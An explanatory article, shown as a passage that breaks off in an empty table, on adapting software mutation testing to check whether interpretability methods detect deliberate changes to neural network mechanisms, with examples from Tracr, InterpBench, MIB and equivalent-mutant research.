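# Mutation analysis of interpretability methods: altering known mechanisms to see whether the method notices

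## What mutation analysis is and how it applies to interpretability

Mutation analysis, or mutation testing, is a software engineering technique for measuring how good a set of tests is. A tester makes many copies of a working program, puts one small fault into each, and runs the tests on all of them. Good tests fail on most of the faulty copies. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what neural networks compute internally and why they behave as they do, has many methods for explaining a model but few ways to tell whether the explanations are right. Researchers could check a method by applying it to a model whose mechanisms are already known, deliberately changing those mechanisms, and applying it again to see whether the explanation changes as it should.

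### Mutation testing on a small function

*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, uses a function that returns the smaller of two whole numbers:

```
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

A test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. The test in the notes is min(1, 2), with an expected output of 1. Changing "less than" to "greater than" makes the function return the larger number, so min(1, 2) returns 2 and the test detects the fault by failing.

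Another alteration deletes the comparison, so the function always returns b. The test min(1, 2) also catches this fault, but min(2, 1) would miss it because the correct answer is b. Whether testing reveals a fault depends on which inputs the tester chose.

The final mutation changes "less than" to "less than or equal". No test can catch it, because the two versions of the function take different paths only when a equals b, and in that case they return the same value.

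Each altered copy is a *mutant*, and the rule that produces mutants of one kind ("replace one comparison sign with another") is a *mutation operator*. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) lists about twenty operators for the programming language C alone. A mutant is *detected* (the older word is "killed") when at least one test tells it apart from the original, and otherwise it *survives*. A mutant that behaves like the original on every input, as the "less than or equal" version does, is an *equivalent mutant*. Its survival is no fault of the tests, so it drops out of the count. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, give the usual definition of the score:

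**mutation score = detected mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)**

For the three mutants of min, the single test min(1, 2) scores 2 out of 2. The single test min(2, 1) detects the "greater than" mutant but misses the deletion, so it scores 1 out of 2.

Testers have simpler measures, such as the percentage of a program's statements that the tests run, but a test can run a statement without checking its result. To compute the mutation score, the tester compares the mutant's output with the original's, so a test counts only if the fault changes the output.

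The score also depends heavily on the choice of mutants. *Fault-Based Testing* calls a mutant useful only if it behaves differently from the original on a small share of the test cases. If a mutant changes a starting value from 0 to 1000, the program may go wrong on every input, so any test would detect the change and the tester would learn nothing. The same is true of an edit that completely breaks a neural network.

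### Where the idea came from

Mutation testing descends from fault seeding, which Harlan Mills of IBM described in a 1972 technical report. According to *Software Quality*, one member of a test team secretly inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the others find as many as they can. Suppose the team finds 15 of 20 seeded faults, along with 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, the 30 are three quarters of the real faults, and about 10 remain. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and *Fault-Based Testing* warns against putting much confidence in such estimates.

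Mills wanted to know how many faults were left in the program. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, instead used planted faults to judge the test data. Their approach assumes that programmers write programs that are close to correct, so a real fault is usually a small departure from the right program (the competent programmer hypothesis). It also assumes that tests which catch small planted faults will catch larger or real ones (the coupling hypothesis).

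*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) sets out the argument for mutation analysis. Suppose a program gives the right answer on all the test inputs, and the inputs also distinguish it from every nearby program that computes something different. If any program in that neighbourhood is correct, this one is. Otherwise, the program is "pathological", meaning that no competent programmer wrote it. The neighbourhood is far too large to search, so the tester tries only the closest neighbours, the mutants, and assumes that tests that rule these out would also rule out the others. This assumption, known as coupling, is an empirical claim and needs its own evidence in each new field where the technique is used.

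### What interpretability methods produce

Most current work concerns transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this research, describes a transformer as a stack of components of two main types: attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the information at each position. All components read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream, so researchers can draw the model as a graph with the components as nodes and the paths between them as edges. The numbers a component outputs for a given input are its *activation*.

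A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to a researcher or algorithm, carries out one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the induction circuit as a well-studied example. Given the sequence A B C A B, a small model predicts C, because C followed B the last time. Two attention heads produce this behaviour together. The earlier one, the previous-token head, copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next position, so the position of C now also holds the information that B came before it. The later one, the induction head, uses that information at the second B to find C and predict it.

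An *attribution method* produces a simpler result, a score for how much each input feature or internal component contributed to an output. For instance, a saliency map estimates how much a slight change to each pixel would affect an image classifier's answer. Barez and colleagues point out that such a map shows which parts of the input matter but not how the model uses them.

To find out whether a component really matters, researchers *ablate* it. They replace its activation with zero, with its average, or with the value it takes on another input, and let the rest of the computation run. If M is some measure of how well the model does the task, the effect of ablating a set of components S on an input x is

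**effect of S = M(model on x) − M(model on x with S replaced)**

Many circuit-finding algorithms repeat this step. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, ablating one connection at a time and removing those whose effect is below a threshold. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, then keeps the connections that score highest.

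Ablation is also the usual way to judge a finished circuit. Researchers ablate everything *outside* the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which gives a *faithfulness score*. If the whole model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one, and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, one common version of the faithfulness score is 3/4. Barez and colleagues say the typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. The score depends on what replaces the ablated parts, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition, so that something counts as a circuit only "under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure".

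### What corresponds to what

| In software | In interpretability |
|---|---|
| Program | Model with a known mechanism |
| Specification of what the program should do | Reference mechanism: the account of the unaltered model that the tester treats as known |
| Mutation operator, such as "replace < with >" | Rule for editing the model, such as "swap two attention heads" |
| Test suite | Interpretability method, with its settings |
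| Tests pass on the original program | Explanation of the unaltered model agrees with the reference mechanism |
| Failing test | Changed explanation, by a criterion fixed in advance |
| Surviving mutant: every test still passes | Altered model that the method does not distinguish from the original |
| Equivalent mutant: same output on every input | Altered model of which everything the explanation claims is still true |
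| Expected output, written into each test | Usually nothing |
| Test that fails at random, which testers discard | Explanation that varies from run to run, which control mutants (built to leave the mechanism unchanged) help to measure |

*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) notes that a test can kill a mutant only if the original program passed that test. Likewise, if an interpretability method explains the unaltered model incorrectly, giving a different explanation for the mutant does not count in its favor.

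Suppose a tester rewrites the previous-token head in an induction circuit so that it copies information two places forward instead of one. Given A B C A B, the model now predicts A, the token two places after the first B. A method that labels each head with its job should drop the label "previous-token head", but a method that only lists the components involved should return the same two heads, since the list is still correct. The edit is therefore a fair test of the first method but an equivalent mutant for the second, so the tester has to know what an explanation describes before deciding whether it should have changed.

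### The missing expected output

A failing software test is conclusive because somebody specified the correct output beforehand, such as 1 for min(1, 2). We have no correct explanation of a large language model to check against, which is largely why we need interpretability methods.

An explanation can change even when the method has not detected the mutation. A method that returned a random circuit on every run would give a different explanation for every mutant, so it would get a perfect mutation score if any change counted as a detection. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reviews evidence that several distinct circuits may implement equivalent behaviour, so a method may also switch from one acceptable circuit to another without having detected the alteration. The analysis therefore needs control mutants and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of control mutants on which the method wrongly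 reports a change. Classical mutation testing has little use for either, because a repeatable test that passes on the original program cannot fail on a mutant that behaves identically.

The opposite mistake is also possible, and *Fault-Based Testing* contains an accidental example. Its worked example is a line-ending converter that one of the authors used regularly and believed to be correct. A test on a file with mixed line endings should have detected one of the mutants, but the original program failed on that file in the same way, so their outputs matched. Checking either output against a stated expected output would have exposed the fault. An interpretability method can go wrong like this when it gives the same mistaken account of a model before and after the edit.

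The tester does have the advantage of knowing what the edit was. Even without a complete correct explanation of the mutant, the tester can often say in advance which part of the old explanation has become false. This provides a small part of the expected output, but only if the mechanism was known before the edit.

### Which thing is on trial

Mutation testing for neural networks already exists, and Panichella and Liem's critique of it shows how easily the roles get mixed up. In 2018 two research groups proposed mutation operators for image classifiers. The operators of one tool, MuNN, edit a trained network, for example by deleting neurons or replacing weights. The other tool, DeepMutation, has operators of that kind and others that act before training, such as Label Error, which mislabels some of the training examples.

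Panichella and Liem compare training to test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first and then revises the program until it passes them. In this comparison, the training algorithm is the programmer, the model is the program, and the labelled examples are the tests, each with its expected output. Label Error therefore alters the tests instead of the program, the reverse of mutation testing. Panichella and Liem conclude that only the operators that edit a model after training clearly fit classical mutation testing.

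They have doubts even about those. Training never duplicates a layer, so a mutant with a duplicated layer does not resemble any error that training would produce. Some neurons also matter far more than others, so it is hard to say which edits are small. Both objections also apply to interpretability, where the competent programmer hypothesis has no obvious counterpart.

Their main advice is to state what is production code and what is test code. Here, the model is the program and the interpretability method is the test suite. The example inputs are part of the method's settings, and the tester keeps them fixed. Retraining is a risky way to make a mutant because even a second run on identical data can give different weights, so the tester then needs separate evidence of the new model's mechanism.

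Existing work under the name of mutation often evaluates something other than interpretability methods. DeepMutation evaluates test data, and the tool in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) evaluates the checks that research code repositories run on themselves. *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (2022) does evaluate attribution methods, but its mutations are biological changes to the DNA sequence that the network takes as input. The best method still failed in half of the mutation scenarios. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also alter the input, editing prompts to language models to test whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict the result. Tools that use the model's activations gave no improvement over reading the transcript.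 Experiments like these show whether an explanation can predict how one fixed model responds to different inputs, but not whether the explanation would have been different for a different model.

Mutation analysis can also alter the explanation instead of the model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng (2026) makes controlled edits to circuits that researchers had already identified and checks whether the faithfulness score ranks the edited versions correctly. Because the circuits are already given, this experiment tests the score rather than an interpretability method. The two designs are easy to confuse because both involve damaging something and looking for a reaction, but altering the model tests the method that produces explanations.

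### What researchers have already done under other names

Most parts of the procedure are familiar. Researchers have scrambled a model's weights to see whether attribution maps change, and Barez and colleagues report that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. Others have planted a hidden behaviour in a network and checked whether interpretability tools can find it. Stephen Casper discusses one such benchmark, built around "Trojan horses" inside neural networks, in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes "unit tests" for claims about circuits. The term comes from software, but the tests rely on negative controls. For example, a proposed mechanism should still hold after irrelevant rewording and should fail on matched cases where it ought not to apply.

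As of December 2026, no published study appears to have carried out the whole sequence on one interpretability method: a known mechanism, a recorded set of mutation operators, the removal of equivalent mutants, control mutants for false alarms, a detection criterion fixed beforehand, and a final score. The standard advice on evaluation doesn't call for it either. Barez and colleagues recommend judging methods on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability, but none of these measures whether an explanation changes when someone alters the mechanism. Stability comes closest, but it requires findings to stay the same when only irrelevant things such as the random seed change, so a method that gave the same explanation of every model would be perfectly stable.

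## Choosing a model with a known mechanism and altering it

A mutation analysis needs a model with a known mechanism, and the model should also resemble the ones people want to explain. Such models are hard to find because the best-understood transformers were built without training, and published accounts of circuits in trained language models are incomplete and sometimes wrong.

### Models compiled from code

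The surest way to know what a transformer computes is to write it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. Some instructions work on each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does. This program computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

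```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Line 1 marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. Line 2 selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. Line 3 averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input x a c x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The compiler represents the program as a graph of operations and computes which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head from a library of hand-built blocks, and assigns the blocks to layers. Each variable gets dimensions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. Finally, the compiler writes out the weight matrices.

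A compiled model's mechanism is "known" in the sense that the tester has the source code. The model should match that code except for compiler bugs and small approximations in numerical MLPs. But compiled models are unusual in that each variable has a labelled place in the residual stream. Anyone can read the mechanism from there, and an interpretability method could do well by exploiting this layout. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. They add that some methods might depend on features found only in trained models, and tests on compiled models would make those methods look worse than they are.

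They also tried to make the models more natural by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The token-share model went from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. A compressed sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (average cosine similarity was about 0.8). It encoded each token's target position differently, so the source code no longer described it exactly.

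### Models trained to implement a given circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the known circuit but sets the weights by training. The method relies on *interchange interventions*, which run a model on one input (the base, b) while giving one component the activation it has on another input (the source, s). For example, if the x-detector in the token-share model receives the activation it has on a a a a, the output becomes zero everywhere, even if the base input is full of x's. A trained transformer that implements the same program should respond the same way.

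Training starts with a compiled model H, an ordinary transformer L, and a map that assigns each component V of H to a matching component V′ of L. Write H[V←s](b) for H's output on b when V takes its value from s. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm makes three updates to L's weights:

1. It picks a component V of H at random, performs the interchange in both models, and reduces the difference between H[V←s](b) and L[V′←s](b).
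2. It picks a component U of L that has no counterpart in H, and reduces the difference between L[U←s](b) and the correct answer for b. This teaches L not to use U for the task.
3. It runs L on b without any intervention and reduces the difference between L(b) and the correct answer.

An older method, interchange intervention training, omits step 2. When Gupta and colleagues trained models that way, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. They included step 2 for their main models and trained them until every interchange on the validation data gave the right result. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU. The collection now has 86 models, 85 of which implement compiled programs.

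In these models, "known" means that the transformer passes the interchange tests. Replacing activations with their averages supported the same conclusion, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) did not. In one of the 16 main models, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output about 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Components outside the circuit can also contribute a constant amount, which interchange tests cannot detect, and they may behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

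The training fixes what each head or MLP does but not how its weights do it, so the reference mechanism is known only at the level of whole components. The training also left very small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based methods performed poorly on these models. A low score for such a method could therefore partly reflect how the model was trained.

### Circuits that people found in trained models

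Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train language models whose circuits are easier to find. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They train the models on Python code and test them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they search for the smallest circuit that performs well when the rest of the model is held at its average activation. These circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

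One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP computes two signals: one indicates whether a token is a quotation mark, and the other indicates which kind. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

The mechanism is now "known" in the sense that people have worked out an account of it and tested that account. The tests are fairly strong. Ablating everything outside the circuits preserves performance on the tasks, and ablating the circuits severely damages it. Gao and colleagues also used one account to predict a failure. The circuit that tracks how deeply a Python list is nested averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal, and the model did fail on longer lists.

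However, the accounts cover only the inputs of each task. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network, and some nodes also respond to other things in the wider training data. Each account took a researcher about a day of work. Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the best ordinary models.

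The best-known circuit in an ordinary language model is the one for indirect object identification, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model predicts "Mary". In their account, some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Michael Hanna and colleagues studied the same model on the Greater-Than task, where it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and favors numbers greater than 32.

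Models like GPT-2 small are the most natural ones available, but their reference mechanisms are the least certain. Gupta and colleagues performed interchange interventions on GPT-2 small with 10,000 indirect-object sentences and found that some components outside the accepted circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Intervening on the first MLP changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the accepted circuit leaves out that MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not studied. If a method's explanation of GPT-2 disagrees with the published circuit, the method may be right.

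### References obtained by testing every part

If a network is small enough, a tester can test every subcircuit and doesn't need a prior account of how the network works. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output has 10 connections, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to keep some and remove the rest. The tester can run them all and list every subcircuit that computes, say, exclusive or. The list is complete for the inputs tried and the chosen way of removing connections, although it often contains several subcircuits that compute the function equally well. The number of subcircuits to test grows quickly with network size, reaching 262,144 for a network with three neurons per hidden layer, which has 18 connections.

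Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, applies a cheaper version of this idea to a larger network, by ablating each connection on its own. The network, flyvis, is a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring follows a map of real neurons, and training on film clips set the remaining parameters. It has 604 connection classes, each covering all the contacts from one cell type to another. For each class j, Dhawan computed

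**effect of j = (M with everything intact − M without j) ÷ M with everything intact**

where M measures how strongly the model signals the direction of a moving pattern. Repeating this for all 604 classes, in ten trained versions of the network, gives a measured ranking of their importance.

The ranking depends on what replaces the missing connection's signal. In the main comparison, Dhawan replaced it with an average from other films, then checked the gradient-based estimates from edge attribution patching against the measured effects. The Spearman rank correlation between the two (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.872 when the estimates assumed the same replacement, but only 0.126 when they assumed replacement with zero.

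The mismatch did much less harm to the search for the 20 most important connections. AUROC for this search, the probability that a randomly chosen important connection scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, fell only from 0.970 to 0.933. A tester who compares whole rankings before and after a mutation must therefore match the replacement, or a method may appear to fail only because the replacements differed.

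This kind of reference is practical for mutation analysis because, after altering the network, the tester can ablate all 604 classes again and measure the new ranking directly. Very small effects need care, though. Dhawan ran each intervention three times because the hardware's results vary between runs, and does not interpret the order of effects close to zero.

### How the MIB benchmark uses such models

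Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare methods on five models in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark). Four are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They trained the fifth, in the style of InterpBench, to implement an indirect-object circuit. Because they know the circuit's connections, they can score methods on this model by AUROC.

The ordinary models have no such answer key, so there the benchmark relies on faithfulness scores. Each method produces circuits C of ten different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. With k for the share of connections kept and f for the faithfulness score, the measure is

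**distance from the model = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1**

so a perfect method scores 0.

A method can score well on faithfulness in a natural model and still fail to find the right connections in a model whose circuit is known. Ablating each connection in turn gave the best faithfulness score of any method for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, 0.02. On the model with the known circuit, the same method had an AUROC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating several connections together.

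Another part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The researchers write down a simple addition algorithm and use interchange interventions to compare it with the language model. Replacing the carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. The language model's answer should change in the same way if the method has found where the model stores the carry. Results for Gemma 2 were at chance. The methods may have missed the variable, or the model may not add in this way.

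MIB never alters its models, so it measures whether a method finds the right answer on the original model, but not whether the method notices a change. Turning it into a mutation analysis would require adding edited copies of its models. The model with the known circuit would be the natural one to edit first.

### A catalogue of mutation operators

| Level | Example | Cost of one mutant | What the tester knows about the result |
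|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | Flip the sign of a weight that separates single from double quotation marks | Almost nothing | The exact change, if the weight's role is known |
| Whole component | Silence an attention head, or swap two heads in a layer | Almost nothing | Which component lost or changed its job |
| Connection | Make a head read a different variable | Almost nothing | The new route, if the tester knows what the variables mean |
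| Source code | Change "x" to "a" in a RASP program | One compilation, no training | The complete new program |
| Training data or settings | Mislabel some examples, or lower the learning rate, and retrain | At least one training run | Usually only what changed in training |

Software engineers have built tools for several of these levels. MuNN and DeepMutation, both from 2018, include operators that edit trained networks directly. In *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026) use four of DeepMutation's operators: adding random noise to weights, shuffling weights, blocking a neuron's output and inverting a neuron's activation. They leave out operators such as removing a whole layer, because earlier studies found these often produce mutants that any test would catch.

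DeepCrime introduces mutations before training. Its 24 operators come from studies of real programming faults, such as choosing the wrong loss function or omitting an activation function. Every mutant needs retraining, usually several times because DeepCrime uses a statistical rule to determine whether a test has detected it. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on a small image classifier in which mutation analysis took under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, and over 123 hours with DeepCrime.

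TensorMutation is meant to avoid retraining by predicting how it would change the weights. It uses a neural network trained on pairs of original models and DeepCrime mutants, from a collection of about 25,000. On nine programs left out of its training, the predicted changes pointed only partly in the right direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.227 (identical directions would give 1). Better predictions still wouldn't solve the main problem for interpretability, which is that nobody knows what a lower learning rate does to a particular circuit.

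Retraining is more useful when the training enforces a mechanism. A tester could change the circuit that an InterpBench model has to implement, retrain the model for a few hours, and confirm the new mechanism with the same interchange tests. Ahmed and colleagues took a precaution that would help here: they trained each original and its mutants from the same random seed with repeatable hardware settings. When they retrained with no real change, the weights were identical, so any difference in a mutant came from the mutation. They left out mutations of the starting weights because the neurons of the original and the mutant would no longer correspond.

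Running the interpretability method on every mutant may take more computation than making the mutants. For ordinary mutation testing, Ghanbari and colleagues reduce the computation by running the unaltered early layers once and rerunning each mutant only from its first altered layer onward. This saved 45% on average over 15 networks, and they prove that the results stay the same. It would save less for interpretability methods, because ablating an early component changes the input to every later layer, and gradients in the early layers depend on the altered layers above them.

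### Three mutants of a token counter

The compiled token-share model is small enough to work through by hand. Its first MLP marks the x's, and its second attention layer averages the marks. The compiler also adds a first attention layer and a final MLP that do nothing. The mutants below are illustrations, not a published experiment.

Mutant A changes "x" to "a" in line 1 of the program. Mutant B changes "<=" to "<" in line 2, so each position averages over only the positions before it. The first position has nothing to average, so its output is 0. The tester makes each mutant by recompiling the edited program.

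Mutant C moves one weight in the attention layer's value matrix, so that the layer reads a dimension of the model's input directly instead of the MLP's output. This dimension is 1 for each x and 0 for every other token, which is the same information the MLP computes.

The table shows how each mutation should affect three kinds of explanation. The input scores measure how much the last output on x a c x changes when a "c" replaces each token.

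| Model | Outputs on x a c x | List of components used | Description of each component's job | Scores for input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | MLP and attention layer | MLP marks x's; attention averages the marks so far | The two x's score equally |
| A | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | No change | MLP now marks a's | Only the a has a score |
| B | 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 | No change | Attention now skips the current position | The last x drops to zero |
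| C | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | MLP drops out | Attention now averages marks from the input | No change |

C is the only fair test of the three for a circuit-finding method, because A and B use the same components as before, although a software tester would discard C as equivalent. For a method that scores input tokens, only A and B are fair tests. Only a method that describes what each component does should respond to all three.

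Recompiling can cause changes unrelated to the intended fault. The compiler uses heuristics to decide where to put each block, so a longer edit might move a component to another layer. A correct explanation would then change even if the algorithm did not. A and B avoid this because they leave the program's graph of operations unchanged.

### One alteration or several

Suppose the tester combines A and C. The MLP now marks a's, but nothing uses the marks, so the model behaves exactly as it does with C alone. A circuit-finding method that correctly drops the MLP has detected C but not A, yet a score that counts the pair as detected credits the method with both. Testing one alteration at a time shows which ones the method detects and which it misses.

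Altering one part at a time can miss mechanisms in which one part compensates for the loss of another. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the main name movers are ablated, so removing one head at a time understates the name movers' role. Dhawan found a related problem in the fly model when keeping only the connections with the largest individual effects. In the median case, this reproduced the behavior only once the set had grown to 320 of the 604 classes. The individual effects were accurate but did not show how the connections work together.

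It makes sense to start with single alterations and then add pairs that the reference mechanism gives some reason to test, such as a head and its backup. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical, because 604 connection classes make 182,106 pairs.

Existing tools often combine several alterations in one mutant without describing them as a combination. Ghanbari and colleagues explain that DeepMutation alters 1% of a network's neurons in each mutant by default. In a network with 10,000 neurons, that is 100 neurons, and a tester would have to work out how all the edits together affect the correct explanation.

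### Choosing the size of a change

The size of a change to the weights can be a poor guide to how much it alters the mechanism. Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100, so that a head attends almost entirely to the selected positions. Selected positions then score 100 and unselected ones score 0, and each receives attention proportional to e raised to its score. If the tester lowers one selected score by 1%, from 100 to 99, that position gets only 37% as much attention as each of the other selected positions. Doing this to the first x in x a c x lowers the last output from 0.50 to 0.41. Raising an unselected score from 0 to 50, a change fifty times as large, has no visible effect.

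It therefore makes more sense to set the size of an edit by its effect on the mechanism. For settings with a range of values, such as the learning rate, DeepCrime uses a binary search to find mutants that tests can detect, but not too easily. An interpretability tester could similarly search for the smallest edit that makes a chosen statement in the reference mechanism false, then add a few larger ones. The tester should check each edit against the reference mechanism, for example with interchange tests, and not with the method under evaluation. Otherwise the tester might keep enlarging the edit until the method responds, which would guarantee a good score.

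An upper limit on damage to the network is also useful. When Ahmed and colleagues generated mutants with DeepMutation++, they used a relative accuracy threshold of 0.9 to screen out badly damaged networks. Accuracy can't serve as the lower limit, because mutant C changes the mechanism without changing any output.

The same researchers compared each predicted mutant with random changes of equal size. For both, they measured how much the inputs it got wrong overlapped with those the retrained mutant got wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median overlap was 0.232 for the predictions and 0.126 for the random changes, but the predictions did better on only five of the nine programs. Much of a mutant's behavior may therefore come from how far the weights moved, regardless of direction. Someone testing an interpretability method can run the same comparison by pairing each deliberate edit with a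 random one of equal size. If the method's explanation changes just as much for both, the method may be responding to general damage rather than to the altered mechanism.

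## Weeding out alterations that change nothing of substance

Before computing a mutation score, the tester has to find the equivalent mutants. Software testers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Their solutions only partly carry over to interpretability, because two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

### Equivalent mutants in software

*Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) explains that a test detects a mutant only if the test runs the altered code, the alteration changes the program's internal state, and that change reaches an output the test can observe. A mutant is equivalent when no possible test can meet all three conditions.

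Grün, Schuler and Zeller's *The Impact of Equivalent Mutants* gives an example from Jaxen, a Java library for searching XML documents. One function counts how deep an item lies in a document, and the mutant starts the count at 1 instead of 0. Every depth comes out one too high, but the program only compares depths with one another, so its results stay the same.

Equivalence is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can recognize every equivalent mutant. If a program runs another program P and then prints 1, a mutant that prints 2 instead is equivalent exactly when P never finishes. A procedure that always recognized equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Many individual mutants are easy to classify, but every automatic tool must leave some undecided or get some wrong.

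People misclassify mutants too. *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, by Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, cites a 1980 study in which testers were given 25 equivalent and 25 detectable mutants and classified about 80% correctly. Classifying by hand is also slow, taking Grün and colleagues about 15 minutes per mutant.

### How common they are

Published rates of equivalent mutants range from about 3% to 45%, mostly because researchers divide by different totals. Grün and colleagues sampled 20 mutants that Jaxen's tests ran but did not detect. Schuler and Zeller (2012), in *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, sampled 140 such mutants from seven Java programs. Kushigian and colleagues sampled 1,992 undetected mutants, including some in code that no test ran, and used this sample to estimate the rate among all mutants.

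| Study | Sample | Equivalent in the sample | Estimated share of all mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grün and colleagues | 20 undetected mutants, one program | 8 (40%), with 2 more undecided | No estimate |
| Schuler and Zeller | 140 undetected mutants, seven programs | 63 (45%) | 7.39% |
| Kushigian and colleagues | 1,992 undetected mutants, seven programs | 215 (11%) | 1.84–5.24% per program, median 2.97% |

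Although equivalent mutants are rare overall, they are common among the mutants that survive testing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent. If the tests detect 800 mutants, the equivalent ones make up 25% of the 200 survivors. If better tests detect 900, the share rises to 50%, and with perfect tests every survivor is equivalent. Counting the equivalent mutants would also cap the perfect tests' score at 95%. The problem is therefore worst when comparing good test suites or good interpretability methods.

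The rate of equivalent mutants also depends on the mutation operator. In Schuler and Zeller's sample, 44 of the 78 mutants that replaced a numerical constant were equivalent, but only 2 of the 12 that reversed a condition were.

### Automatic detection

One simple check is to compile the original program and the mutant, then compare their machine code. Compilers simplify programs as they translate them, so differently written programs sometimes come out identical. If the mutant's machine code matches the original's, the two must behave identically. Papadakis and colleagues tested this check on C programs. It found about 30% of the equivalent mutants in a set classified by hand, and it removed more than 7% of all mutants from six large programs.

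The compiler check works less well in Java, where Kushigian and colleagues estimate that it finds only 3–5% of equivalent mutants. They built a tool that looks for common reasons a mutation has no effect, for instance by working out which values a variable can take. On 19 Java projects, the tool found 8,776 equivalent mutants in 325 seconds, while the compiler check found 2,124 in 2,938 hours.

Language models now do better than compilers at detecting equivalent mutants in standard collections. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that use a language model's internal representation of the code. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found). The best classifier scored 82% on Java and 75% on C, compared with 51%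 and 10% for the best compiler checks. The comparison puts compilers at a disadvantage, because the researchers counted every mutant that failed to compile as a wrong answer.

Training the language model itself on the task worked best. Simply asking models such as GPT-4 whether two pieces of code were equivalent worked less well, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may do much better.

A mutant that compiles to the same machine code as the original program is equivalent to it, so the compiler check can only err by missing some equivalent mutants. A language model can also wrongly discard a mutant that the tests should have detected, which makes the tests look better than they are.

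### Outputs and mechanisms

Even in software, whether a mutant is equivalent depends on what a test is allowed to look at. Kushigian and colleagues exclude tests that measure running time or use reflection, a Java feature that lets a test read a program's private data. Without that rule, a test could detect the Jaxen mutant by reading the depth directly. Interpretability methods exist to look at a model's internals, so the tester has to check for changes in the mechanism as well as in the outputs.

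| | Mechanism unchanged | Mechanism changed |
|---|---|---|
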